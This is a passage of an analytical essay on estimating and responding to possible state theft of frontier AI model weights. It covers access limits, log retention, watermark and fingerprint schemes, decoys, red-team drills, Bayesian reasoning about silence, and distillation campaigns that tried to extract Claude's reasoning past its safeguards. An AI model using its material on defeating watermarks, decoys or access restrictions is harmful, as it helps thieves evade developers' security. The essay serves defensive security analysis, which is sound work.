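These figures could be far off in either direction. They rest on a single programme that was exposed, which makes exposure look more common than it is. More than 200 people, including Vetrov, must have known about Line X, so the true rate per person was probably lower still. The comparison between the group sizes is more reliable than the percentages. Using a stolen model widely, for instance to speed up a country's AI research, would greatly increase the risk of a defector unless the state hid the model's origin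 from its users.

Gouzenko, who enciphered reports, and Vetrov, who evaluated them, both exposed thefts they had not carried out. A state that stole a model would likewise need people to test it, maintain it and report on its usefulness. Any of them might be able to reveal the theft, even if the hackers stayed loyal.

A defector could prove a theft of weights more easily than the walk-in's document could prove the theft of warhead blueprints. A hundred consecutive weights would fit on a sheet of paper, and the developer could search its files for them. Even if each number had a 1% chance of matching by luck, the chance of all hundred matching at a given position would be 1 in 10²⁰⁰, and a model with a trillion weights has only about 10¹² positions to check. A match would show that somebody outside the company had obtained at least part of the file, but not who had taken it. The developer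 would still have to consider whether the source had got the numbers from one of the company's employees.

In most of these cases, proof arrived so late that a stolen AI model would already have lost much of its value. The W-88 was still one of the most advanced American warheads in 1999, at least 11 years after China obtained information about it. AI models become outdated much faster. If costs kept falling at the yearly rate Ord cites, matching a $200 million model would cost only about $12,000 after seven years. That rate may not last so long, but even after two or three years, a model would have lost most of its lead over its competitors.

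Late exposure can still be useful if the thief is still stealing. Vetrov's documents came too late to recover what Line X had taken in the 1970s, but they helped Western governments break up its network in Europe. A developer that learned in 2029 of a theft in 2026 could do little about the stolen model, but it could check the systems that hold its newest model for the same intruder.

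## What can a developer do in advance so that a theft would show?

A developer has to make most of its preparations for detecting a theft before the theft happens. A tip that arrives two years afterward is of little use if the developer has deleted its records from that time or never knew how many copies of the weights it had. Some preparations make the developer more likely to notice a theft, while others help it interpret a sign it has already received, which can let it confirm a suspected theft.

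### Fewer copies, all of them listed

A developer can't watch over copies it doesn't know about. RAND (2024) therefore expects a developer at SL2 either to block unapproved copies or to search its network for them regularly. At SL3, the developer keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places and limits how many people have each kind of access:

- up to 100 people may run their own programs on the weights, through a connection that lets out very little data;
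- up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network;
- up to 20 may make copies, and each copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive.

Once the developer has a complete list, any copy that isn't on it is a warning sign. But a search for exact duplicates would miss a compressed copy, and xAI says Li compressed the files he took. The list also doesn't help if someone reads the weights directly from an approved machine, as a technician at a cloud provider might.

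These limits would disrupt research. RAND notes that popular software for debugging models and studying how they work requires full access to the weights. Some experts it interviewed thought weights could be secure only if the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Anthropic has reduced the number of staff and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. This was part of a wider 2026 effort that moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new features.

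### Records that outlast the intruder

Companies commonly keep security logs for 90 days, and spies often stay longer than that. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on break-ins investigated in 2025 by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Intruders went undiscovered for a median of 14 days overall, but 122 days in espionage cases. Break-ins that used BRICKSTORM, a program that gives attackers lasting hidden access, averaged 393 days. A company that discovers such an intruder on day 393 and keeps logs for 90 days has lost the logs from the first 303 days, including the record of how the intruder got in.

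If Google had kept only 90 days of records, its search in late December 2023 would have missed all of Ding's uploads from 2022 and early 2023.

Mandiant's figures leave out undetected intruders, so the true durations may be longer. A developer worried about state attackers should keep its records for several years. This need not cost much if the records focus on access to the weights. A million entries a day, at a kilobyte each, add up to 365 gigabytes a year, less than a fifth the size of the two-terabyte model in the earlier example.

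The developer must also prevent an intruder from erasing the records. RAND recommends keeping logs in a system that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones. At SL4, it also recommends a one-way hardware link that sends the logs to a separate network. Mandiant advises companies to set an alarm for when a machine unexpectedly stops sending logs. A similar alarm might have exposed the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's contractor filters much sooner.

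Even permanent records can't show copying that no system recorded. Mandiant has seen attackers take control of the software that runs many virtual computers on one machine, then copy a virtual computer's whole disk without logging in to it. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) explains that investigators also find few traces on routers and similar network devices, because these have little storage and can't run the usual security tools.

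Somebody also has to read the records. Mandiant recommends regular hunts, in which analysts look for an intruder without waiting for an alert, for instance by ranking authorised activity by how common it is and examining the rarest. The affected organisations were the first to detect 52% of the break-ins Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 43% the year before. That figure includes break-ins detected through ordinary alerts as well as hunts, and it isn't the chance of noticing a break-in, because it leaves out those nobody noticed. A hunt is unlikely to expose an employee who steals the weights during routine work.

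### A different mark in each copy

A developer can change a few numbers in each stored copy, too slightly to affect the model's answers, and record which changes each copy has. If a stolen file turns up, the changes show which copy the thief took and whose access to investigate. Cryptographers call this traitor tracing. *ZK-Trace* (2026) points out that proving who owns a model, identifying which recipient leaked it and surviving later changes to the model are separate abilities, so a watermark that proves ownership may not identify the source of a leak.

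*Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to mark the table that a model uses to turn units of text into numbers. Each recipient's copy has marks in different places and its own secret key, and the method needs no retraining. The researchers report that the marks survived further training, pruning and shuffling in three models with two to eight billion weights. They assume that the thief never gets the unmarked original, so a developer would have to guard its master copy especially well.

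A thief with two marked copies can average them to blur the marks. *AquaLoRA* (2024) tested this on image models whose marks were strings of zeros and ones. Where the two marks had the same digit, the merged model kept it, and where they differed, the result was random. A long enough mark can still identify both copies. Suppose each mark has 160 random digits. Two marks agree on about 80 of them, so the merged model matches each of the two on about 120 digits (the 80 they share and half of the rest). It matches any other copy's mark on only about 80, give or take 6, so both stolen copies stand out. The difference shrinks as the thief merges more copies.

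*BlackCATT* (2026) found that simple marks were not enough when people merged their copies of a model, but marks designed for this attack worked much better. Pruning the merged model made the source harder to identify but also reduced the model's accuracy. The paper warns that a thief may prefer an earlier version from training, which is slightly worse but less well marked. A developer should therefore also mark the versions it saves during training.

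These weight marks can be read only from the suspect model's files. To recognize a stolen model that it can only question, the developer can plant different questions and answers in each copy beforehand. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, planted 24,576 such pairs in a model with eight billion weights without making it noticeably worse. Planting them takes extra training for every copy, whereas *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes ways to mark image models that typically need only an adjustment to the weights. Planted questions are also easier to defeat, as Nasery's later attacks on such schemes showed.

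Marks don't make a hidden copy more likely to be found. They also can't identify the thief if a hundred people could reach the same copy, which is another reason to limit access.

### Decoys that nobody has reason to touch

A decoy is a fake file, password or machine that triggers an alert when someone uses it. RAND suggests putting a fake copy of the weights on a poorly secured server that no employee has access to. Anthropic said in 2025 that it uses decoys but did not describe them. RAND also says that many experts believe decoys don't work, but experiments in ordinary network security are more encouraging.

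*Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, 2022) describes tests with professionals whom companies hire to attack their networks. In the first, decoys made up 19% of the machines but drew 83% of the attacks by a three-person team. The second involved more than 130 people, some of whom faced a network with 50 real machines and 50 decoys. Everyone who faced that network set off a decoy alert before breaking into a real machine. Those told that there might be deception attacked twice as many decoys as those told nothing. In another experiment, cited in *Evaluating Deception and Moving Target Defense with Network Attack Simulation* (2023), decoys on websites detected 67% of 150 participants, with few false alarms.

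The perfect score in the larger test was due in large part to the number of decoys. An intruder who tries five machines at random on a network that is half decoys has a 97% chance of hitting at least one. If only 1% of the machines are decoys, the chance is about 5%. The three-person team learned to avoid detection after reading the decoy system's user guide, although it had to work more slowly and use older methods. A state could get the same information from an employee, so a developer should tell very few people where its decoys are.

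Simple decoys are cheap, but they need upkeep. Badly configured ones can miss attackers, give a false sense of security and even help attackers get in, according to *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance*, Infosecurity Magazine's report on lessons from a trial by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre with 121 organisations. A program that searches the developer's network for stray copies of the weights will also open the fake ones and set off alerts. If the developer exempts that program from the alerts, an intruder who takes control of it can search without triggering them. Decoys are weakest against an insider who already knows where the real weights are and doesn't need to search.

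### Deposited tests and warnings from outside

If a developer deposits fingerprint tests with a third party in advance, it should deposit many separate ones, because running a test may reveal its questions to a rival, who can then block them. Nasery and colleagues advise assuming that each planted question is useless once someone has tested it. With 24,576 questions, a developer could run more than 2,400 tests of ten questions each. Depositing them takes little effort, but a thief who breaks into the third party could learn them all. The tests also don't work if a state has the model and lets no outsider question it.

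Outside warnings are a more promising way to learn of a hidden theft. Of the organisations in Mandiant's 2025 investigations, 34% first heard about the break-in from an outside party. Another 14% heard from the attackers, as is common in extortion, but a state that wants to keep its copy secret is unlikely to tell the developer.

A warning has to reach someone who can act on it. GitGuardian's first alert about xAI's exposed key went to the employee who had leaked it, and the key still worked nearly two months later. A developer can publish a contact that its security team monitors day and night, and agree with other developers on how to pass on warnings. It can also get security clearances for a few employees so that they can receive classified information. The clearances take time, and the developer will have to investigate some false warnings.

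Good records make a brief warning much more useful. An intelligence service that wants to protect its source may be willing to give only an account name and a month. If the developer has kept its logs, it can check what that account did. But a channel for outside warnings doesn't help if the thieves are the only outsiders who know about the theft, or if the service prefers to stay silent.

### Safe ways for people to report

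Colleagues sometimes notice what software misses. RAND cites a US Defense Department report on employees convicted of taking data, which found that in almost 40% of cases people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. Many innocent employees also act oddly, so the figure doesn't show that such behaviour is a good sign of theft. Suppose one of a company's 1,000 employees is a thief with a 40% chance of seeming suspicious, and 5% of the others seem suspicious too. Fewer than 1% of the suspicious employees would be thieves. Managers should treat a report as a reason to check the records quietly, or innocent people will suffer and staff will stop reporting.

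RAND recommends making it easy for staff to report a lost device without blame, and telling them how to go outside the company, for example to the FBI, if a senior official is involved. Outsiders also need a way to report what they find. Many companies already pay them for reporting security flaws, and could do the same for evidence of stolen files. The security team can test staff reporting by having someone make employees a suspicious offer and counting how many report it. Reporting works poorly against hackers who never meet the staff and against an insider who behaves normally.

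### How often would the developer notice?

A developer can test its preparations by hiring a team to attempt a theft and seeing whether the developer's staff notice. Anthropic already uses simulated attacks to find weaknesses, but this kind of drill would measure how often an attempt succeeds unnoticed.

The team should try to steal a dummy file as large as the weights, so that a mistake doesn't expose the real ones. Only a few managers should know about the drill, and they should decide beforehand what counts as noticing the theft and set a deadline for it. RAND recommends giving the team employee logins and details of the system's design, and having it start some attempts from the server that holds the weights.

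Suppose the developer notices 6 of 10 drills. Its best estimate of the detection rate is 60%, but with so few drills, the 95% confidence interval runs from 26% to 88%. If the true rate were 26%, the developer would have about a 2.5% chance of noticing six or more drills. If the true rate were 88%, the chance of noticing six or fewer would be about the same.

| Drills noticed | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
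|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 26% to 88% |
| 24 of 40 | 60% | 43% to 75% |
| 60 of 100 | 60% | 50% to 70% |

Even a developer that noticed all ten drills could not rule out a true detection rate of 69%. These ranges also assume that the drills are independent. Ten attempts by the same team along the same route provide less evidence than ten independent drills, especially if the staff learn what to look for.

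Software can run many more attempts at low cost. At SL4, RAND recommends a program that sits beside the weights and keeps trying to send data to the internet. This is a good way to discover that a control has stopped working, but it tests only the routes its programmers thought of.

More drills don't correct the bias from hiring a team weaker than a state. A hired team probably won't bribe a technician, threaten an employee's family or use up a valuable secret software flaw. It also has less time. Participants in the larger decoy experiment had two days, though more than half usually spent a week or longer on a job. Ferguson-Walter thinks the time limit probably made many of them less cautious. Giving the team logins and design details offsets some of these disadvantages, since a real thief might have to steal them first.

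Suppose the 60% detection rate holds for the routes the team tried, the developer would notice only 10% of thefts by routes the drills didn't cover, and a state is equally likely to use either kind. The overall rate would then be 35%. The 10% is a guess, so the developer should try several values to see how much the overall rate changes.

Drills measure only the developer's own monitoring, because the hired team doesn't release a rival model or produce a defector. The detection probability, d, also includes the chance that such outside evidence reveals a theft later. If monitoring would catch 35% of thefts, and outside evidence would by now have revealed 10% of the rest, d is 35% plus 10% of the remaining 65%, or about 42%.

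## What does the absence of evidence say?

If a developer has seen no sign of theft, that is some evidence that none occurred, but its strength depends on how likely a theft would have been to produce a sign. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability after new evidence, gives the revised probability of theft from two numbers. The prior, p, is the probability the developer assigned to a theft before considering the absence of signs. The detection probability, d, is the chance that the developer would have noticed a sign by now if a theft had happened.

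### The formula

Among 1,000 developers that each have a 20% prior probability of theft, thieves have copied the weights of 200 on average. If d is 50%, 100 of these victims have noticed a sign and the other 100 have not. If there are no false alarms, the 800 developers with no theft have noticed nothing either. So 900 developers have noticed no sign, and 100 of them, or about 11%, are victims.

The same steps work for any p and d. The probability that a theft happened and stayed unnoticed is p(1 − d), and the probability that no theft happened is 1 − p. These two cases cover every way of seeing nothing, and they add up to 1 − pd. The probability of theft after silence is therefore

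p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

| Prior | After silence, if d is 10% | If d is 50% | If d is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5% | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 18% | 11% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 47% | 33% | 9% |

Seeing no sign of theft is very reassuring if a developer has excellent detection, but the reassurance shrinks to almost nothing as detection gets worse. With the 42% chance of detection from the earlier example with drills, seeing no sign would lower a 20% prior probability of theft to about 13%.

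### How silence gains weight with time

A theft that happened long ago has had more chances to come to light. Suppose monitoring catches 35% of thefts during the copying, and each year outside evidence exposes 10% of the thefts that are still hidden. For a theft with a 20% prior, the numbers change like this:

| Years since the possible theft | d | Probability of theft after silence |
|---|---|---|
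| 0 | 35% | 14% |
| 1 | 42% | 13% |
| 3 | 53% | 11% |
| 5 | 62% | 9% |
| 10 | 77% | 5% |

The lack of reported thefts today is therefore better evidence that no weights were stolen in 2023 than that none were stolen last month. Even a few years may not be long enough, since exposure often took longer in the historical cases. In a 2019 operation that Nevo describes in the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, hackers thought to work for Russian intelligence hid a back door in software updates from the company SolarWinds. They had about 14 months of undetected access to their victims, who included Microsoft, the Pentagon and a cybersecurity firm.

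The table is also too optimistic about later years, because it gives every thief the same 10% yearly risk of exposure. Suppose instead that half of the possible thieves are careless, with a 50% risk each year, and half are careful, with a 2% risk. For simplicity, ignore monitoring. After five silent years, the probability of a theft by a careless thief, who would have sold the model or bragged about it, has fallen from 10% to 0.3%. The probability of a theft by a careful one, such as an intelligence service, is still about 10%.

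### Channels that fail together

A developer has several ways of learning about a theft, but their chances of missing it can simply be multiplied together only if they are independent. If monitoring, comparison with rival models and tips from outside were independent and each had a 30% chance of revealing a theft, all three would miss it 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%, of the time. The chance of detection, d, would then be about 66%, and finding no evidence would lower a 20% prior probability of theft to about 8%.

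But a thief who evades one channel is often good at evading the others. Suppose each channel catches 55% of careless thieves and 5% of careful ones, and the two kinds are equally common. Each channel still catches 30% on average, but d is only 53%, and the probability of theft given silence is 11%. If all three channels catch exactly the same thefts, d is 30% and that probability is 15%.

Nevo says the SolarWinds attackers installed back doors in 18,000 organisations and further malicious software in more than 200. If each of 200 victims had an independent 5% chance of noticing, the chance that none of them would is about 1 in 29,000. But the victims' defences shared a weakness, because they all trusted updates from the same supplier. An AI developer's ways of detecting theft can share weaknesses too. An alert system and a later investigation may rely on the same incomplete logs, and watermarks,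 planted questions and comparisons of style all fail if a state that stole the weights never shows anyone its copy.

### The argument over the slogan

"Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is an old saying among scientists. The geologist Thomas Sheppard quoted it in 1895 in a dispute about glaciers, crediting his colleague Dugald Bell. Two years later Bell himself argued from missing evidence, writing that if the sea had once covered the land, it should have left traces all over the country, but it had left none.

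Donald Rumsfeld, then the US defense secretary, made the saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" famous again. In *Press Conference* (2002), he said he had gone back over intelligence on important countries and found significant events that governments had missed for two, six or 13 years. He warned that people treat what they have read in intelligence reports as everything that exists. The saying is sensible advice when the probability of detection is low, but the philosopher Elliott Sober showed in 2009 that it is wrong as a rule of logic.

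Sober's example is the search for fossils of a form intermediate between two species. Finding one would support the idea that the species share an ancestor. Strevens (2008), replying to Sober in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, points out that if a find is more probable when the idea is true than when it is false, then finding nothing must be less probable when the idea is true, because the chances of finding and not finding add up to 100% in both cases. A search that could support an idea could therefore also count against it.

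Likewise, if theft makes a sign more likely, the absence of a sign is some evidence that no theft happened. Sober charitably reads the slogan as saying that absence of evidence is often only very weak evidence of absence. When d is 1%, seeing no sign lowers a 20% prior probability of theft to 19.8%, a difference the developer could safely ignore.

Strevens offers another reading, that absence of evidence is usually not *objective* evidence. Everyone can agree that finding no fossil counts against the intermediate form, but scientists will disagree about how much, because they disagree about how likely its bones were to fossilize and lie where the expedition dug. He thinks agreeing that it counts against the form is worthless without some agreement on how much. Finding a fossil would settle the matter even for scientists who disagreed about the odds of finding one, because a form that never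 existed leaves no fossils.

This describes the developer's difficulty well. Suppose two advisers both start with a 20% probability of theft, but one thinks d is 10% and the other thinks it is 90%. After seeing no sign of theft, the first will lower the probability to 18% and the second to 2.4%. If a hundred consecutive weights from the developer's secret file turned up abroad, the advisers would agree at once. But Strevens's conclusion is about what should count in science, where researchers can leave a question open. A developer has to decide how much to spend on protection this year, and it can run drills to make part of d less subjective.

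Strevens also sets aside cases in which nobody really looked, such as an expedition whose truck broke down on the way to the fossils. Finding nothing in such cases is no evidence at all. A developer whose alerts have stopped working is in the same position, except that it may believe it is still monitoring for theft.

### Reading silence as proof of skill

The opposite mistake is to treat the lack of evidence as a sign of the thief's cunning. American intelligence agencies made this mistake about Iraq. In October 2002 they judged that Iraq had biological weapons, probably had chemical ones, and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found no stockpiles of these weapons and no revived nuclear programme. *Case Study*, a chapter in the 2005 report of a commission appointed by the US president, examines what went wrong.

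Iraq had used chemical weapons and deceived inspectors before, so the commission did not blame analysts for being suspicious, but it did blame them for letting the suspicion grow so strong that they required proof that the weapons did not exist. Nuclear analysts said that only specific information from a very well-placed, reliable source could have convinced them that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear programme. Before the war, several human sources said that Iraq had no such weapons, and intelligence officers took this for disinformation.

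Iraq's purchase of aluminium tubes is an example of this reasoning. Most agencies thought the tubes were for enriching uranium. Iraq said they were for rockets, and their dimensions and material matched those of tubes in rockets it had declared to inspectors in 1996. Analysts dismissed this explanation as a cover story. The commission concluded that they had built a theory that "almost could not be disproved", because they treated facts on either side as support for it. According to the Arms Control Association, a Senate committee had found in 2004 that a presumption of concealment skewed the assessments.

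Rumsfeld saw the same fault in his opponents. After UN inspectors reported finding "no smoking gun", Rumsfeld (2003), in *DoD News Briefing*, complained that if they had found something, people would have said that inspections were working and needed more time. His objection was fair, because a result can't support a conclusion that someone would have drawn either way, but it applied at least as well to his own government's analysts.

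*Case Study* describes other errors that could easily recur in a theft investigation. American satellites more than doubled their coverage of suspected Iraqi weapons sites between 2001 and 2002, and analysts who didn't know this mistook the increase in pictures for an increase in activity. A developer that searches its logs harder after a rumour will likewise find more odd logins, whether or not there is a thief. Analysts also let their confidence in one judgment raise their confidence in another. Those studying chemical weapons had been moving towards the view that Iraq had little, until a source code-named Curveball made up a story about mobile biological laboratories. They reasoned from his story that a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too.

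The analysts had learned from an earlier failure to distrust an absence of evidence. In November 1990 the agencies judged that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had not detected a formal, coordinated programme. After the Gulf War they discovered a large one. They had given the absence of evidence too much weight, as if d were high. By 2002 they were mistakenly treating it as a sign that Iraq was hiding a programme. If Iraq really was good at hiding things, d was low, and finding nothing should have left their suspicion roughly unchanged and could not have justified increasing it.

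We can infer something about a thief's skill from the absence of evidence, but only if we assume there was a theft. In the example with careless and careful thieves, five years without evidence raise the probability that a thief, if there is one, is careful from 50% to 97%. Over the same period, the probability that there was a theft falls from 20% to about 10%. Someone who notices only the first change will worry more about theft even though it has become less likely.

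The one exception is that silence can be evidence of theft when the developer knows its systems normally produce frequent false alarms. The formula leaves this out because it ignores false alarms. Suppose an ordinary week has a 60% chance of at least one false alarm, but that chance falls to 5% if a thief has disabled the alerts. A week without alarms then raises the probability of theft from 20% to about 37%.

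### Why distil a model you have already stolen?

Some public facts offer indirect evidence about theft. The most discussed is how hard Chinese companies have worked to distil American models. A company with Claude's weights could query its own copy as often as its chips allowed, without using false identities, and could read the model's raw reasoning.

Anthropic describes efforts that make little sense for a company that already has the weights. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. One company sent over 12,000 requests, each using a different trick, to learn which would make Claude reveal its reasoning. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. Zhipu tried to extract Fable's cybersecurity skills, gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results, and switched to models it considered less well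 guarded. If it had held Fable's weights, it could have trained away the safeguards built into them and run the model without the external ones. According to Just Security, OpenAI reported similar efforts to a congressional committee, saying that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions.

Invented numbers show how far this evidence reaches:

| Explanation | Probability before | Chance of large distillation campaigns | Probability after |
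|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese AI companies have the weights | 5% | 30% | 1.7% |
| Only an intelligence service has them | 15% | 90% | 15.5% |
| Nobody has stolen them | 80% | 90% | 82.8% |

The distillation campaigns are strong evidence against the first explanation. But they lower the total probability of theft only from 20% to about 17%, because a company that doesn't know its government secretly has a copy would be just as likely to distil the model as one whose government has no copy.

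The evidence against the first explanation has a weakness, because a company short of chips might distil a model through the developer's service even if it had a stolen copy. The think tank CNAS (2026) points out that distillation uses American infrastructure to generate the data, which saves Chinese developers' own limited computing power for other work. If that raises the 30% to 60%, the probability of the first explanation becomes 3.4%. The argument is also specific to each model. Zhipu's struggle with Fable is good evidence that Zhipu lacked Fable's weights, but we can infer little from it about other models' weights. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, but the general public has no access to them, so this is little evidence either way.

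### What the capability gap adds

If a Chinese company had released a lightly disguised copy of the best American model, its model would be about as good. But the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, still trail the best American ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding when a public closed model first matched each open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and by 3 December Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368.

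Other estimates of the gap are a little higher. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates about 4.4 months from the length of the tasks models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. One possible reason is that developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, so the lower figures may understate the lag.

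A gap of this size is weak evidence against theft by a company. Someone who copied a leading model in September and took two months to disguise and release it would also appear about two months behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. This gap is no reason to suspect Moonshot, because distillation and Moonshot's own research can explain it, and Anthropic can compare the published files with its own files. Trailing is also normal for companies that nobody suspects. For example, Amazon's open-weight model Ergo was 177 days behind on Raschka's measure.

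Raschka cautions that developers may have reached these scores earlier with private models. If so, the true lead is longer than the public one, which makes it less likely that Chinese companies have the strongest internal American models and have built public products on them. The length of the lead doesn't indicate whether an intelligence service keeps a copy for its analysts.

It is reasonable to reply that a service may hold the weights and not share them. Ultra shows that governments can restrict a valuable secret to very few of the people who could use it. But a government that wanted its companies to catch up would give up a large benefit by keeping the weights from them. Theft followed by strict secrecy is also a narrower claim than theft, so it must start with a lower probability. Someone who switches to the narrower claim each time a public sign fails to appear, without lowering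 the overall probability of theft, is repeating the error about Iraq.

The evidence for theft mostly concerns opportunity. Leading developers' descriptions of their own security, along with outside assessments, suggest that a determined state could get in. Nevo adds that the software used to train and run AI models is less secure than most other software, and that Chinese rules require researchers to report the flaws they find to the government, which passes them to its hackers. These are reasons for a high prior, but a developer that has already used them to set p at 20% should not raise it again each time someone repeats them.

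### Published estimates

Few people have put a number on the probability of theft, and most of the numbers in circulation answer a different question.

| Estimate | What it is about | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| About 25% | A major AI company announcing a theft of its weights | One commenter's judgment |
| About 6% | A large cloud provider considering a theft from Anthropic worthwhile within a year | Habryka's judgment |
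| Almost two-thirds | A leak when 50 employees have access and each is 98% trustworthy | Nevo's arithmetic, with an assumed 98% |

The first figure comes from a comment on a prediction market, published by the forecasting site Mantic. The commenter notes that, to count, a theft must succeed, involve the weights and not just code or data, and lead to a public announcement, which companies have strong incentives to avoid. The commenter also cites a security forecast from *AI 2027*, a scenario of AI development. In that scenario China steals a model in early 2027, but the date is assumed rather than measured.

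The commenter's 25% estimate for an announcement implies a much higher probability of theft. If victims notice half of all thefts and announce half of those they notice, a single theft would have to be certain for the chance of an announcement to be 25%. If they notice 70% and announce 70% of those, the probability of theft would be about 51%. The commenter may believe theft is that probable, but the 25% estimate is more likely to be too high.

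Forecasting questions about weight theft can only count thefts that are discovered, because somebody has to be able to tell when the answer is yes. Mantic's *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights* covers thefts before 2030 that become public and that someone attributes to Russia, so an undetected theft would count as a "no".

The record is also too short to rule out a high rate of theft. The commenter counted no documented theft from a major company in the market's first two and a half years. The Russian question lists five companies as likely to qualify (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), so that period covers 12.5 company-years. If documented thefts happened at random, at a rate of 0.24 per company per year (about one per company every four years), there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in that time. If only half of all thefts became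 public, the true rate could be twice as high.

### Which inputs are measured

| Input | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Distillation traffic | Counted by Anthropic on its own service; who was behind it is Anthropic's judgment |
| Gap between public models | Measured, with results from about three to ten months |
| Gap to private models | Unknown outside the companies |
| Detection by monitoring | Measurable with drills, though no leading developer has published a rate |
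| Detection through outside evidence | A guess, informed by a few historical cases |
| Whether a state would share stolen weights | A guess |
| Prior probability of theft | A guess, informed by security assessments |

The two numbers in the formula are thus mostly guesses. If p could be anywhere from 5% to 50% and d anywhere from 10% to 60%, the probability of theft after silence lies between 2% and 47%. Fixing d at 42% still leaves a range of 3% to 37%, while fixing p at 20% and leaving d unknown narrows it to 9% to 18%. People who disagree about whether someone has already stolen a leading model's weights therefore mostly disagree about how likely a theft was in the first place, and more years of silence will settle that only slowly.

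## How should a developer act when theft can be neither confirmed nor ruled out?

Security teams often deal with cryptographic keys that may have leaked, so they have a routine for it. A key is a secret number that lets its holder log in to a system or read protected messages. If a company suspects that someone has copied a key, it issues a new one and sets its systems to refuse the old one. Replacing a key usually takes little enough effort that the company doesn't need proof of theft first.

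A thief's copy of a model still works after the developer replaces the model. A developer who treats a model as stolen therefore has to prepare for someone hostile to use it without the developer's safeguards.

### What it means to treat a model as stolen

The developer can start by warning the people the model could harm. It knows the model's abilities better than anyone, so it can tell a hospital or a power company what kinds of attack to expect. It can do this without announcing a theft, because it can truthfully say it can't rule out an attacker having a model this capable.

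The developer can also use its own copy of the model to find software flaws before the thief does, and help the software's makers fix them. Anthropic has done something similar without suspecting theft. In April 2026 it gave Mythos Preview to a limited group for defensive work under Project Glasswing, which Fortune (2026) describes as a head start for defenders of critical software. The Miami Herald reports that Anthropic later added organisations that run power grids, water systems, hospitals and communications networks. According to Anthropic, a major attack on some of these could affect more than 100 million people.

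Besides fixing flaws, organisations at risk need to notice and remove intruders faster. In its September threat report, Anthropic (2026) argues that AI's ability to find and exploit flaws at scale gets too much of the attention. It thinks the greater danger is that AI helps attackers throughout an operation, letting them work faster, attack more targets and use fewer resources.

The developer should also stop counting on safeguards that work only on its own service. In its February risk report, Anthropic rated its models' contribution to the risk of known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It assumed a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and relied heavily on classifiers to block them. Someone with a stolen copy would face no classifiers. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company also plans to keep customers' data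 from its most capable models for 30 days because some attacks become visible only across many requests, but it would never see the requests made to a stolen copy.

Anthropic already applies a stricter test to its weaker models, which it considers low-risk because they would give an attacker little help "even if fully accessible". A developer that suspects theft should ask whether the same is true of its strongest model and revise any safety claim that depends on it being true. The developer can't restore the safeguards on a stolen copy, but it can avoid telling a government or its own board that those safeguards still protect the public.

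Finally, the developer should protect its next model better. In April 2026, Anthropic's security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Anthropic says it then set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, made internal services verify each other's identity and retired old infrastructure. Staff reassigned to this work could return to their normal jobs only once their team met strict criteria, which most teams did by early summer.

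### When is the probability high enough?

These steps cost money and time, so a developer can't take all of them whenever someone raises a suspicion. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a programme of warnings and repairs would cost $50 million. If someone has stolen the weights, the theft will do $2 billion of harm, and the programme would avert 25% of that, or $500 million. The programme's expected benefit then exceeds its cost if the probability of theft is above 10%.

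At a probability of theft p, the programme averts p × $500 million on average. That exceeds its cost if p is above 10%. In general, the developer should act if

p > C / (L × r),

where C is the cost of acting, L is the loss if the weights are stolen, and r is the share of that loss that acting would avert.

In the earlier examples, a developer with a 20% prior and no sign of theft put the probability of theft at 11% if its detection probability was 50%, and at 2.4% if it was 90%. The programme is worth its cost at 11%, where it would avert an expected $55 million, but not at 2.4%, where it would avert only about $12 million. So a developer that has seen no sign of theft should still act if its detection probability is 50%, but not if it is 90%.

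The loss, L, can matter as much as the probability. If L were $20 billion, the threshold would fall to 1% and both developers should act. L should include only the harm the thief could do with the stolen model beyond what it could do with the best model otherwise available to it. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* considers GLM 5.3, which people can use without an invitation, as capable as the restricted Mythos 5. If that is right, stealing Mythos 5 would add much less harm than its abilities suggest.

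Many steps are useful even if nobody stole anything. Repairing a flaw in hospital software, for example, protects the hospital from attackers whichever model they use. If $40 million of the programme's benefit would come regardless of theft, the possibility of theft has to justify only the remaining $10 million of the cost. The threshold then falls from 10% to 2%, so even the developer with a 2.4% probability of theft should act.

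### What is an investigation worth?

Before spending the $50 million, the developer at 11% (exactly one in nine) could try to find out whether there was a theft. Knowing for certain would save it the $50 million in the eight cases out of nine without a theft, so certainty is worth about $44 million.

| Probability of theft | Better choice without investigating | Value of certainty |
|---|---|---|
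| 2.4% | Wait | $11 million |
| 10% | Either | $45 million |
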